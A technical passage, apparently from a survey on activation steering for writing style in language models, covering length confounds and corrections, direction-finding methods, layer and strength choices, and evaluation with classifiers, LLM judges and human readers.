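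Style contrast sets have the same weakness, although none of these vectors was for a style. If all the formal texts contain bullet points and all the casual ones are plain paragraphs, a test set that pairs style and layout the same way cannot distinguish a formality vector from a bullet-point vector.

Multiple-choice results may also not carry over to free text. Gao and colleagues tested vectors made with Panickssery and colleagues' method on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector raised the margin for the refusing answer by 3.76 in the larger model and 2.80 in the smaller one, but it did not measurably increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector had no positive effect on the multiple-choice margin but made free-text answers more sycophantic.

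### An example with a known answer

Four remedies are in use or easy to adapt: matching, regression, projection and concept erasure. A small example with a known answer makes them comparable. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that

- changing a text from casual to formal at the same length adds (1.0, 0.3)
- each extra token adds (0, 0.02)
- formal texts average 120 tokens and casual texts 80, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group
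- nothing else affects the activations

The gap in length is 40 tokens, so the difference of means is

v = (1.0, 0.3) + 40 × (0, 0.02) = (1.0, 1.1)

Length accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1 in the second coordinate. The aim is to recover (1.0, 0.3).

### Matching and balancing

Matching changes the contrast set and leaves the subtraction as it is:

1. Count the tokens in each text.
2. Sort the texts into narrow bins, such as 90 to 100 tokens.
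3. In each bin, subtract the mean activation of the casual texts from that of the formal texts.
4. Average the results over the bins that contain both styles.

As a formula,

v = Σ pₖ × (formal mean in bin k − casual mean in bin k)

where the weights pₖ add up to 1. With narrow enough bins, the two sides have almost the same length and the result is (1.0, 0.3).

For a format with only a few variants, a researcher can balance the set completely by writing every formal and every casual text both as prose and as a list. Gao and colleagues tested the equivalent for answer letters. They built a vector under each of the six possible assignments, averaged the six and rescaled the average to the original length. They then compared the effect on the index with the effect on the meaning:

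| Model | Index minus meaning, original vector | Index minus meaning, balanced vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

A negative number means that meaning had the larger effect. Balancing helped in all four models, though not quite enough in Mistral. On the original test alone, the balanced vector would have looked much worse, because its effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26. But when the model had to answer with the word "expected" instead of a letter, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

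Matching texts by length fails when the styles do not overlap in length. It can also select unusual texts. For example, the casual messages that are as long as formal letters may be the rambling ones, so the vector would partly represent rambling. Asking a model to rewrite texts to a fixed word count can also make them less typical, because the model may pad the casual version or cut the courtesies from the formal one. Each additional property to match leaves fewer usable pairs.

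### Regression on the confound

Regression keeps all the texts and estimates the effects of style and length together. For text i, let sᵢ be 1 if the text is formal and 0 if it is casual, and let Lᵢ be its number of tokens. The model is

hᵢ = a + βsᵢ + γLᵢ + error

where a, β and γ are vectors with one entry per coordinate of the activation. Least squares gives γ, the effect of one extra token, and β, the difference between formal and casual texts of the same length. The steering vector is β. In the example, γ = (0, 0.02) and β = (1.0, 0.3), the same answer as matching. Further confounds, such as the number of bullet points, become further terms in the equation.

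A tempting shortcut is to regress the activations on length alone, subtract the predicted values and take the difference of means of what is left. This attributes part of the style to length, because the formal texts are longer. In the example, the estimated effect per token becomes (0.0125, 0.02375). Over 40 tokens that is (0.5, 0.95), which leaves

(1.0, 1.1) − (0.5, 0.95) = (0.5, 0.15)

The vector points in the right direction but has half the magnitude it should. The shortcut shrinks the vector more when text length and style are more closely linked.

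Including the style label avoids this, as long as length varies within each style. If every formal text had exactly 120 tokens and every casual text exactly 80, the regression could determine only the sum β + 40γ = (1.0, 1.1), not β and γ separately. Regression also assumes that each extra token has the same effect. If going from 20 to 60 tokens changes the activations more than going from 200 to 240, a straight line gives the wrong correction.

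### Projecting the length direction out

Projection works on a finished vector and does not need the original texts. It requires a second vector ℓ for length, and removes the part of v that points along it:

v′ = v − [(v · ℓ) / ‖ℓ‖²] ℓ

With ℓ = (0, 1), the example gives (1.0, 1.1) − 1.1 × (0, 1) = (1.0, 0). Projection removes everything along ℓ, whatever its source, so it removes the 0.3 that came from formality as well as the 0.8 that came from length.

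How much of the style effect is lost in projection depends on the angle between the style and length directions. Here the loss is small because most of the style effect lies in the first coordinate. If the style effect were (0.3, 1.0), projection would keep less than a third of its magnitude. Someone who wants a formal tone with no change in length might prefer the projected vector (1.0, 0), since a push of 0.3 in the second coordinate equals the effect of 15 extra tokens.

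Gao and colleagues show a less favourable case. They found a small set of directions that most affect the scores of the answer letters. The part of the steering vector within this set had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but 96.3% of its effect on the index. The remainder had 1.0%. Removing the part that carried the index effect did not reveal a stronger effect on meaning, however. That effect was already small, at 0.018 on a scale of probabilities, and it fell to 0.006. Projection can clean a vector that contains a useful style component, but it cannot supply one. (The principal-component step in Causal-Steer also discards directions, but it selects them by variance and not by their link to a confound.)

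Projection may also fail to prevent the unwanted change. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examines vectors for one behaviour that also bring out another. After the second behaviour's direction was removed at every layer with the formula above, the vector could still produce both behaviours, so the overlap between the two directions did not fully explain the connection. Length could change in a similar way. A model steered towards formality might write "I regret to inform you that", which makes the text longer although nothing pushed directly towards length.

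### Concept erasure

Projection removes one direction, but a linear probe might still read length from other coordinates. Concept erasure changes the activations until no linear probe can do so. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues proposed *iterative nullspace projection*, which works as follows when the property is length:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict length from the activations.
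2. Remove the direction of w from every activation: h′ = h − [(w · h) / ‖w‖²] w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and repeat, until a probe does no better than guessing the average length.
4. Take the difference of means of the final activations.

This method can fail when formality itself predicts length. In the example, the first probe has weights (−15, 50) and predicts length exactly. Removing its direction turns v into about (1.22, 0.37), which still points in the right direction. But the remaining coordinate is higher for formal texts, which are longer, so a second probe can use it to predict length. The method then removes that coordinate too, leaving (0, 0). Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so the method would not reduce them to zero, but it can still remove the style direction along with length.

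LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the job in one step and changes the activations as little as possible on average. For a single property such as length, the formula is

h′ = h − c × [b · (h − μ)] / (b · c), with b = Σ⁻¹c

Here μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation's coordinates, and c contains each coordinate's covariance with length. The vector b is used like a probe, to estimate length from the activation. LEACE then subtracts a multiple of c, which usually points in a different direction from b. This removes every coordinate's covariance with length.

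On the unmatched texts of the example, c = (10, 19) and b = (−15, 50). The vector becomes (0.5, 0.15), as with the regression shortcut, because the covariance with length again includes some formality. The result improves if the researcher computes μ, Σ and c on other texts, in which formal and casual writing have the same distribution of lengths. Then c = (0, 8), and applying the formula to the original contrast set gives (1.0, 0.3). These other texts can be about anything, as long as both styles affect the activations in the same way as in the original texts.

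The results side by side:

| Method | Vector |
|---|---|
| Plain difference of means | (1.0, 1.1) |
| Matching on length | (1.0, 0.3) |
| Regression on style and length together | (1.0, 0.3) |
| Regression on length alone | (0.5, 0.15) |
| Projection | (1.0, 0) |
| Iterative nullspace projection | (0, 0) |
| LEACE, unmatched texts | (0.5, 0.15) |
| LEACE, computed on balanced texts | (1.0, 0.3) |

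The example favors regression and LEACE because every effect in it is linear. The guarantees of both erasure methods also cover only linear probes. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may still recover the length of the text from what remains after erasure.

### When no matched examples exist

Matching texts by length is impossible when registers differ too much in length. No contract is eight words long, for example, and few chat messages run to ten pages. Every alternative to matching requires an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the data.

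Regression can estimate the effect of a token from the variation among contracts and among chat messages, then extend it across the gap between them. The correction is

v′ = v − (gap in length) × γ

Unlike projection, this method subtracts only the part of the length direction that is due to the gap in length. In the example, it subtracts 40 × (0, 0.02) and keeps the 0.3. But the estimate relies on the straight line also holding at lengths where there are no texts.

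Researchers can also cut all texts to the same number of tokens before recording the activations. This equalises the token positions in the averages, but the first 50 tokens of a contract are a title and a list of parties, so they don't represent a short contract. A researcher can also have a model write the missing cases, such as a contract clause the length of a text message, but the vector then depends on how well the model writes a kind of text that has few real examples.

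Sometimes the missing cases cannot exist. A haiku is short by definition, so its style cannot be separated from its length. The researcher can then only report that the vector captures style and length together, and measure how much it changes the length.

### Checks on a finished vector

To test whether the score v · h correlates with length, the researcher computes it for texts not used to build the vector and compares it with their token counts, separately for formal and casual texts. Mixing the styles would produce a correlation merely because formal texts are longer.

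The correlation should be small but need not be zero, because a real style direction can overlap with length. It is more useful to measure how many extra tokens raise the score as much as a change of style does. With the raw vector (1.0, 1.1), changing the style at constant length adds 1.33 to the score and each token adds 0.022, so about 60 extra tokens have the same effect as the style change. With the true vector (1.0, 0.3), it takes about 182. The projected vector (1.0, 0) does not respond to length at all, so it would do best on this check even though it has lost part of the style.

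**Steering at a fixed output length.** The researcher generates many steered and unsteered answers, sorts them by length, and has judges compare the formality of answers of similar word count. If the difference in formality disappears, the vector was mainly changing length. Cutting all answers off at 100 tokens is simpler, but it removes the closing phrases of longer answers, which may be part of the style. The report should also include the lengths of the uncut answers, since a vector can change both length and formality. The same comparison works for format, for example by rating only answers without lists.

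One way to check whether a style vector also encodes length is to compare it with a pure length vector. Stolfo and colleagues' recipe can produce one by adding "Provide a long answer" to each of about 50 varied queries and averaging the differences in activations. A cosine near 1 between the two vectors is a clear warning that the style vector largely encodes length, but a low cosine is weak evidence that it doesn't. Gao and colleagues built vectors from the same contrasts at two different tokens, and their cosines were only 0.03 to 0.18. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also reports that the choice of source activations alone substantially changes how well steering works. Both vectors should therefore come from the same layer and the same kind of token.

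To test whether a formality vector does more than a length vector, a researcher can compare their outputs. The researcher steers with the length vector until the answers gain as many words as they do under the formality vector, then compares the formality ratings. If the length vector raises the ratings just as much, there is no evidence that the formality vector does anything more than the length vector.

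Random vectors are a weaker control than non-random ones. In one test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, and a random vector of equal length had an effect of 0.175. But three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. With only the random vector as a control, the intended vector's effect would have looked specific to its task.

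## Choosing the vector, the layer and the strength

After building a contrast set, the researcher still has to choose how to compute a direction from the activations, which layers and tokens to add it to, and how strongly to add it. A poor choice on any of these can make a good contrast set look useless.

### Six ways to compute a direction

Most of the vectors described so far are differences of means, but researchers also use several other methods:

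| Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | from one group's average to the other's | the gap between the averages |
| First principal component | where the pair differences spread most | 1 |
| Probe weights | where a classifier best separates the groups | a matter of convention |
| Gradient descent | whatever makes the model produce a given text | a result of training |
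| Sparse autoencoder | one feature from a learned dictionary | usually 1 |
| Prediction | the output of a second network | a result of training |

The first principal component runs into the problem noted for Causal-Steer: subtracting the average would remove the very shift that the researcher wants. Zhang and colleagues and Shrivastava and colleagues get round this by adding the negative of every pair difference to the set, so that the average is already zero. For a unit vector u, the method then maximises

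average of (u · δ)² = (u · v)² + variance of (u · δ)

where δ is the difference within a pair and v is the difference of means. The result points along v only if v is large compared with the scatter around it. Suppose every pair difference has 2 as its first coordinate, while the second is 3 in half the pairs and −3 in the other half. Then v = (2, 0). The average square is 4 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to v.

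A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that Chen and colleagues used, approximates each activation by a sum of a few dictionary vectors:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors d are the same for every text, b is a constant, and most of the strengths f are zero for any one token. To steer, the researcher finds a feature that is active on, say, fearful text and adds its vector d. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) takes its directions for fear and sadness from an existing autoencoder of this kind. Confounds can still enter when the researcher picks the feature, even though the method does not subtract one group of texts from another, because a feature that is active on fearful texts may be responding to hospitals rather than to fear.

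### Why the difference of means tends to do well

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the difference of means with principal components and classifier weights under the same conditions. They prove that the difference of means is the vector v that minimises

average of ‖h(positive) − h(negative) − v‖²

over the pairs. This is the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the difference of means would recover it in full, while a classifier might get the direction roughly right and the length wrong. But the criterion is distance between activations. It gives equal weight to every coordinate, including those that have no effect on the text.

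Their experiments used a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking, none of which was a style. In multiple-choice tests, the difference of means performed best on all seven. It gave the target answer an average probability of 62 to 88%, depending on the behaviour, compared with 40 to 79% for the classifier and 36 to 64% for the first principal component of the differences. When they plotted the activations for one behaviour, the positive and negative examples separated along a direction almost perpendicular to that component.

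The difference of means may have performed best partly because it had a suitable length. Im and Li multiplied each vector by at most 3, but the principal component has length 1 and the classifier's vector was much shorter than the gap between the means. The result was closer in free text, which matters more for style. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and Im and Li measured each vector's effect as the difference in ratings between steering forwards and backwards. The difference of means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three, including corrigibility, where the classifier led by 7.58 to 2.28.

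The difference of means does badly on inputs that already show the target behaviour. When Im and Li looked only at questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding this vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 points. The classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. The difference of means runs from the average negative example to the average positive one, so adding it to an activation that is already among the positive examples moves it beyond them. If formal texts average (2, 1) and v = (2, 0), a text at that average moves to (4, 1), where there may be no natural text. A formality vector could therefore spoil replies that were already formal enough. Stolfo and colleagues' rule for formats avoids this because it doesn't change an activation that has already reached the target value.

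Shrivastava and colleagues chose the principal component for their customer-support model because it separated the empathetic and formal styles most. They computed a vector for each style by each method and averaged the cosine between the two vectors over the layers. The average was 0.41 for principal components, 0.49 for logistic regression and 0.53 for differences of means. A low cosine is a weak reason to choose a method, because two random vectors would have a cosine near zero and would steer towards neither style.

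### Steering Alpaca-7B

Konen and colleagues were the first to study steering for style systematically. They compared vectors made by averaging sentence vectors, trained with Subramani and colleagues' method, with vectors made by averaging the model's activations on the sentences. In both cases they subtracted the average for all other styles in the dataset, so the joy vector is the average for joy minus the average for sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust.

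The vectors were added to Alpaca-7B at layers 18, 19 and 20, where probes had also done well. The model then answered 49 subjective prompts, such as "How do you define art?", and 50 factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" Automatic classifiers scored the sentiment or emotion of the answers.

On the subjective prompts, the scores moved in the intended direction as the steering strength λ rose. The vectors from averaged activations had the stronger effect on sentiment, and steering towards positive worked better than steering towards negative. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours per dataset, while training the sentence vectors took about 150 hours each for the restaurant reviews and for Shakespeare. For comparison, Konen and colleagues also gave the unsteered model instructions such as to write "in a positive manner". These instructions hardly changed the sentiment but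 had a much larger effect on emotions.

Steering made almost no difference on the factual prompts. Konen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a user would not want an angry answer about the boiling point of water. The result also means a measured effect depends on the choice of prompts. If they had averaged over all 99 prompts, the effects would have looked about half as large.

High strengths produced nonsense, especially with the trained vectors. When steered towards sadness at λ = 1, the model described a character as "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly sadly". The strength at which this happened varied with the style and the prompt. An answer steered towards Shakespearean English was flowery but still readable at λ = 1.6. Konen and colleagues scored sentiment with VADER, which looks up words in a sentiment dictionary. It would rate a string of "sadly" as strongly negative,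 so a style score alone cannot show where the text breaks down.

The vectors also contained confounds from the contrast set. The sentiment vector came from restaurant reviews, and when the model described a typical family's day in 1980 while steered towards positive sentiment, the day consisted of a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with a variety of flavours. The evidence for Shakespearean style is weaker than for sentiment and emotion because it consists of sample answers without scores.

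### Imitating an author from three abstracts

In their October 2026 study of authors' styles, Popp and colleagues supplied the outline of a paper and three other abstracts by its first author. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers.

They computed one kind of steering vector by hand. For each of the three papers, the model wrote a neutral abstract from the outline, and they subtracted the neutral abstract's average activation from that of the author's real abstract. They then averaged the three differences and added the result at layers 18 to 20 with λ = 0.875.

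A second network predicted the other kind of vector:

1. A frozen encoder that recognises authors turns each of the three abstracts into a vector.
2. The network shrinks these to 128 numbers each and averages them.
3. It combines the average with a code for the layer and outputs a steering vector for that layer.
4. During training, Qwen writes with these vectors added, and the error in predicting the author's real abstract adjusts the second network. Qwen's own weights do not change.

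This method needs no neutral abstracts and no search for λ, because the network learns how long each vector should be. A similar network predicts adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. The fine-tuning baseline was a single adapter trained on all authors, with the three abstracts in the prompt.

Style accuracy is the share of abstracts that their classifier attributes to the right author. The preference rate is how often an LLM judge prefers the generated abstract to the author's real one.

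| Method | Style accuracy | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| No style information | 31.0% | 97.9% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% |
| Hand-made steering vectors | 34.5% | 94.3% |
| Predicted steering vectors | 35.0% | 89.6% |
| Predicted adapters | 36.5% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | – |

Hand-made vectors beat the content-only baseline by about seven abstracts out of 203. Fine-tuning gained 18.8 points, but the judge usually preferred the real abstract to the fine-tuned model's output. The order was the same on 328 authors new to all the methods, where the baseline scored 22.9%, hand-made vectors 26.2%, predicted vectors 28.4% and fine-tuning 37.5%.

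The preference rates exaggerate how much fine-tuning harms the writing. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, because the judge could not tell it from the real abstract. The unstyled abstracts score 97.9% because the judge favours the way models write. Much of the fall from 97.9% is therefore expected if the imitation succeeds, and only the part below 50% clearly indicates worse writing. The fine-tuned model's writing did get worse, since Popp and colleagues found frequent repetitions in its abstracts. A high preference rate for steering likewise partly reflects how little steering changed the text.

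### Two perpendicular vectors with the same score

The hand-made and predicted vectors differed in style accuracy by only one abstract, yet they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was −0.03 at layer 18, −0.05 at layer 19 and −0.04 at layer 20, about what two random vectors would have. Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support an author's style, so a researcher need not find a special style direction, though one might still exist.

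Several explanations of the result don't require two separate directions for style. The first concerns the metric, since a gain of seven abstracts is small and two vectors can each produce it by changing the text in different ways.

Both vectors might also make the text more human in general, which would explain why both kinds scored above the baseline, but not why they are perpendicular. Popp and colleagues did not control for this possibility.

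A few large coordinates may also dominate the cosine. The hand-made vectors concentrate their length in a small number of coordinates, while the predicted ones spread it evenly. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (0, 1) have a cosine of only 0.1, but they steer equally well if the first coordinate has no effect on style. Some coordinates of Qwen activations are far larger than the rest, and Li and Subramani found the same in a related model.

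Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this last point into a general argument. For a small push, the change in the model's next-token scores is approximately

change in scores ≈ λJv

where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate. If J sends some vector n to zero, then v and v + n have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of n. The cosine between two equivalent vectors can then be almost anything. Observing the output cannot tell a researcher which of them the model itself uses.

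Their experiments support the argument less well. For each of five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment, they built one vector as a difference of means and another as the first principal component. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores of the outputs differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (−0.54) and the outputs hardly differed, which is easier to explain by weak steering than by two different vectors producing the same sentiment.

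In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of equal length to v. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, v alone changed the next-token scores by 43.7, and the extra vector changed them by a further 40.9. They point out that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores more. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of that replacement. A ratio of about 0.71 would be expected from the distances alone, because adding the perpendicular vector moves v by ‖v‖, while replacing v with a random vector of equal length moves it by about √2 ‖v‖. In Llama the ratio fell as low as 0.47, so there the perpendicular vectors had less effect than the distances would suggest.

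The argument from J is sound for small pushes, so cosine similarity cannot show whether two style vectors do the same thing. But vectors with the same style score can differ in everything else they change, so the argument does not support Popp and colleagues' further suggestion that refining a contrast set may only tune an arbitrary choice. For example, a sentiment vector from restaurant reviews and one from film reviews might both make answers more positive, but only the restaurant vector would also fill an answer about a family's day with mentions of food.

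### Which layers to steer

Researchers usually find that steering works best in the middle of the model. Im and Li got the best results around layer 13 of their Llama model, and steering the residual stream worked better than steering at points inside a layer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) swept all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and all 64 of Qwen3.6-27B, and found the strongest effects in the middle for both of its traits, compassion and honesty. Popp and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers can reshape an early change, while a change near the end leaves too few layers to turn it into different wording.

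The best layer within that range depends on the model and the feature. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that steering works best at different depths for different concepts, and that for some, a small change in layer or strength makes it much worse. A researcher who tests a single layer may wrongly conclude that no vector works. The layer with the strongest effect is not always the best choice. In *ORBIT* (2026), a vector for humour and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B had a trait score of 0.7 at layers 4 and 28 and 6.1 at layer 16, where the coherence of the text fell to 50, apparently on a scale of 100.

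Would steering at every layer be better still? Popp and colleagues tried it with their hand-made vectors at λ = 1, on a separate set of validation abstracts:

| Layers | Style accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18–20 | 36.0% |
| 20–22 | 35.0% |
| all 36 | 2.5% |

At 2.5%, the classifier could no longer use even the topic. Popp and colleagues suggest that the pushes accumulate. At each of layers 18 to 20, the hand-made vector is about a third as long as the activation, and each layer passes on what the previous ones added.

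This double counting can be severe. Suppose the gap between an author's abstracts and the neutral ones grows by one unit per layer, from 1 after the first layer to 36 after the last. The difference of means at layer 20 already includes the growth from layers 1 to 19. Adding each layer's vector at all 36 layers therefore shifts the final activation by 1 + 2 + … + 36 = 666 units, more than 18 times the real gap. Adding the vectors only at layers 18 to 20 gives 57 units, less than three times the gap at layer 20. A researcher could avoid the double counting by adding at each layer only the increase since the previous one.

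The predicted vectors still worked when applied at all 36 layers, with 35.0% accuracy on the test set, because the second network had learned them together and could make each one as small as necessary. Restricting them to layers 18 to 20 lowered the accuracy only to 34.0% and raised the preference rate from 89.6% to 97.5%. For the predicted adapters, the same restriction improved both figures. The number of layers a researcher can steer at once depends on how they obtained the vectors.

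### Strength relative to the activation

The same value of λ can be a slight nudge in one model and a wrecking ball in another, since activations differ greatly in length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried strengths of up to 5,000 for a Gemma model and up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose activations were shorter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

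h′ = h + α‖h‖ v/‖v‖

With α = 0.3, the push is 30% as long as the activation it changes. In Popp and colleagues' model, activations have an average length of 39.9 at layer 18 and 49.4 at layer 20, so the average push would be 12.0 and 14.8, respectively. Their vectors, both hand-made and predicted, were 18 to 36% as long as the activations. Scaling the push to the activation's length also makes comparisons between methods fairer, because a principal component and a difference of means then produce pushes of equal length.

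However, scaling a difference of means discards its length, which is useful for judging the pairs. Braun found that the differences within single pairs have similar lengths in different datasets, while the lengths of their averages vary widely. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Two differences of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. A short difference of means is therefore a sign that the pairs don't give a consistent direction for the style.

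One likely reason that strong pushes produce nonsense is that the model's components rescale the residual stream to a standard size before they use it. Suppose that an activation has length 10 and the push is perpendicular to it. After a push of length 3, the original activation still makes up 10/√(10² + 3²) = 96% of the length of the rescaled vector. After a push of length 30, it makes up only 32%. The prediction then depends mostly on the steering vector, which is the same at every step, so the model may repeat the word that this vector makes most likely, which would fit the string of "sadly".

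As the strength increases, the style score typically rises and then falls, while coherence only falls. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found this pattern over strengths from 1 to 20. The style score falls because a nonsensical answer no longer expresses a style that a judge can recognise.

Differences in push length can also make one vector look gentler than another. *Creative Collision* (2026) steered a model towards the styles of two film directors and found that an even mixture of the two vectors damaged the text less than either vector alone. The paper attributes this to the mixture being a weaker push. Both vectors had length 1 and their cosine was about 0.29, so their average had length √((1 + 0.29)/2) ≈ 0.80.

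### Which tokens to steer

The researcher also chooses which tokens receive the vector. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an emotion vector at three layers to every token, and does so again at each step of generation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares this with three narrower options, and lists the highest multiplier that it used for each:

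| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

The models tolerated steering 10 to 27 times as strong when most of the prompt stayed untouched. This is plausibly because steering every prompt token leaves the model without an intact copy of the question, whereas a steered output token can still draw on the unsteered prompt through attention. A strength reported in one paper therefore doesn't carry over to another that steers different tokens.

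Steering only the last prompt token changes the start of the answer directly and the rest only through attention, so the style may fade in a long text. Steering all output tokens applies the vector throughout the answer, but this affects names, numbers and code as well as the words that carry the style. *Right Token, Right Time* tests a compromise in which a rule picks a fixed number of output tokens to steer, while the vector, the layer and the strength stay the same.

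### Searching for a setting

Since layer and strength interact, researchers usually search over both. A common rule is to find the highest style score among the settings whose text remains coherent. *Persona Dosing* (2026) calls the result *coherent reach*:

coherent reach = highest average trait score among settings with average coherence ≥ 75

LLM judges give both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Subbiah and colleagues used the same floor when they tuned their vectors for writing traits:

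1. Try strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at layers 16 and 20, with five random questions for each setting.
2. Discard the settings with an average coherence below 75 and keep the one with the highest trait score.
3. At that layer, try strengths up to 0.5 above and below the winner in steps of 0.1, and choose again by the same rule.
4. Stop early if any setting reaches a trait score of 90 with a coherence of at least 75.

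This takes about 20 settings and 100 answers per trait, but a full search needs many more settings. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose in the manner of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, tested 224: 28 layers with eight strengths each, from 5% to 50% of the activation's length. The most effective settings were in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, where coherence was already falling. Steering from calm to stormy prose was also easier than the reverse, so a setting tuned in one direction may be too weak in the other. The paper keeps eight settings and chooses among them as the text proceeds.

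An average can hide broken answers. If nine answers have a coherence of 83 and the tenth has 3, the average is exactly 75 and the setting passes. To avoid this, a researcher could also limit the share of answers below the floor.

Instead of a floor, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) maximises a weighted product:

objective = trait^0.7 × coherence^0.3

The two rules can disagree. Take three settings with these scores:

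| Setting | Trait | Coherence | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 90 | 67.8 |
| Medium | 80 | 76 | 78.8 |
| Strong | 95 | 60 | 82.8 |

The coherence floor of 75 selects the medium setting. The product of the trait and coherence scores selects the strong one, because a large gain in the trait makes up for the loss of coherence. A floor is safer for text that people will read.

A researcher comparing two steering methods should hold coherence equal, since otherwise the method that steers more strongly tends to score higher on style. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this by binary search. It starts with strengths from 0 to 10 and tries the midpoint. If the text is more coherent than the target level, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. Once it has strengths that give coherence just above and just below the target, it interpolates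 between their trait scores to estimate the score at the target.

As with probes, the best-scoring of many settings owes part of its score to luck, particularly when each score is based on only five answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* therefore chooses the strength on half of its questions and reports results on the other half. The search still optimises only what the judges measure, so if the formality judge gives longer answers higher scores, the search will favour the layer and strength that lengthen the text most. This can undo the benefit of matching the contrast set for length. A further condition can prevent this, such as discarding every setting that changes the average length by more than 10%.

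## Which styles can be steered, and how well

Steering has worked best for strong emotions, formality and simple formatting, and worst for rhyme, screenplays and the voices of famous people. The studies used different models, steering strengths and measures, and some of the measures are affected by length or topic as readily as by style.

### How researchers measure success

Of the ways to measure style, automatic classification uses the fewest resources. A classifier returns the probability that a text is, for example, joyful, but like a probe, it can rely on topic instead of style.

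Style embeddings can also give higher scores to text that is long or copied. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite Reddit posts in the style of another user and compared the results with a sample of that user's writing. On LUAR, an embedding for recognising authors and one of their measures, a plain instruction to imitate the sample scored 0.849, while every other method with this model scored between 0.626 and 0.656. But the posts rewritten with the plain instruction were 23 times as long as the originals and copied much of their wording from the sample. Tran and colleagues therefore report the change in length and the word overlap with the sample next to each style score.

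An LLM judge can apply a definition such as "uses rhetorical questions", whereas a classifier needs new training data to do so. But judges have biases. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, longer replies earned higher scores for friendliness, and Popp and colleagues' judge nearly always preferred a model's plain abstract to the author's real one.

Classifiers and judges are used in place of human readers, who also find it hard to ignore content. A report of a burglary may seem fearful even in flat prose. Readers may also interpret the same question differently from one another. Asked how comprehensible a text is, one person may mark it down for bad grammar and another for a difficult subject.

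A coherence score measures whether the text is fluent and makes sense. A fluent answer to a different question can still score well, so some studies also score relevance. Short answers have fewer chances to become incoherent, so a vector that shortens text can seem less damaging than it is.

### A test with 190 readers

Most steering studies rely on automatic scores alone. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues recruited 227 native English speakers online for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (January 2026). They kept 190 after excluding people who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast.

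The model was a modified version of Llama 3 8B, chosen because it had responded best to steering in preliminary tests. Vectors for six emotions were built from Reddit comments and added at every layer. The model responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, with each vector at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people rated all 48 responses to each prompt for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7.

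The table shows the average rating for the target emotion. The last column compares the readers' ratings with the scores of an emotion classifier.

| Target emotion | Unsteered | λ = 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

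Steering strengthened five of the six emotions but had no effect on surprise. A shortage of examples cannot explain this, since the dataset had 5,839 comments for surprise and only 814 for fear, which did become stronger. Joy peaked at 4.63 when λ = 0.30, and it had less room to rise because the unsteered texts already sounded fairly cheerful.

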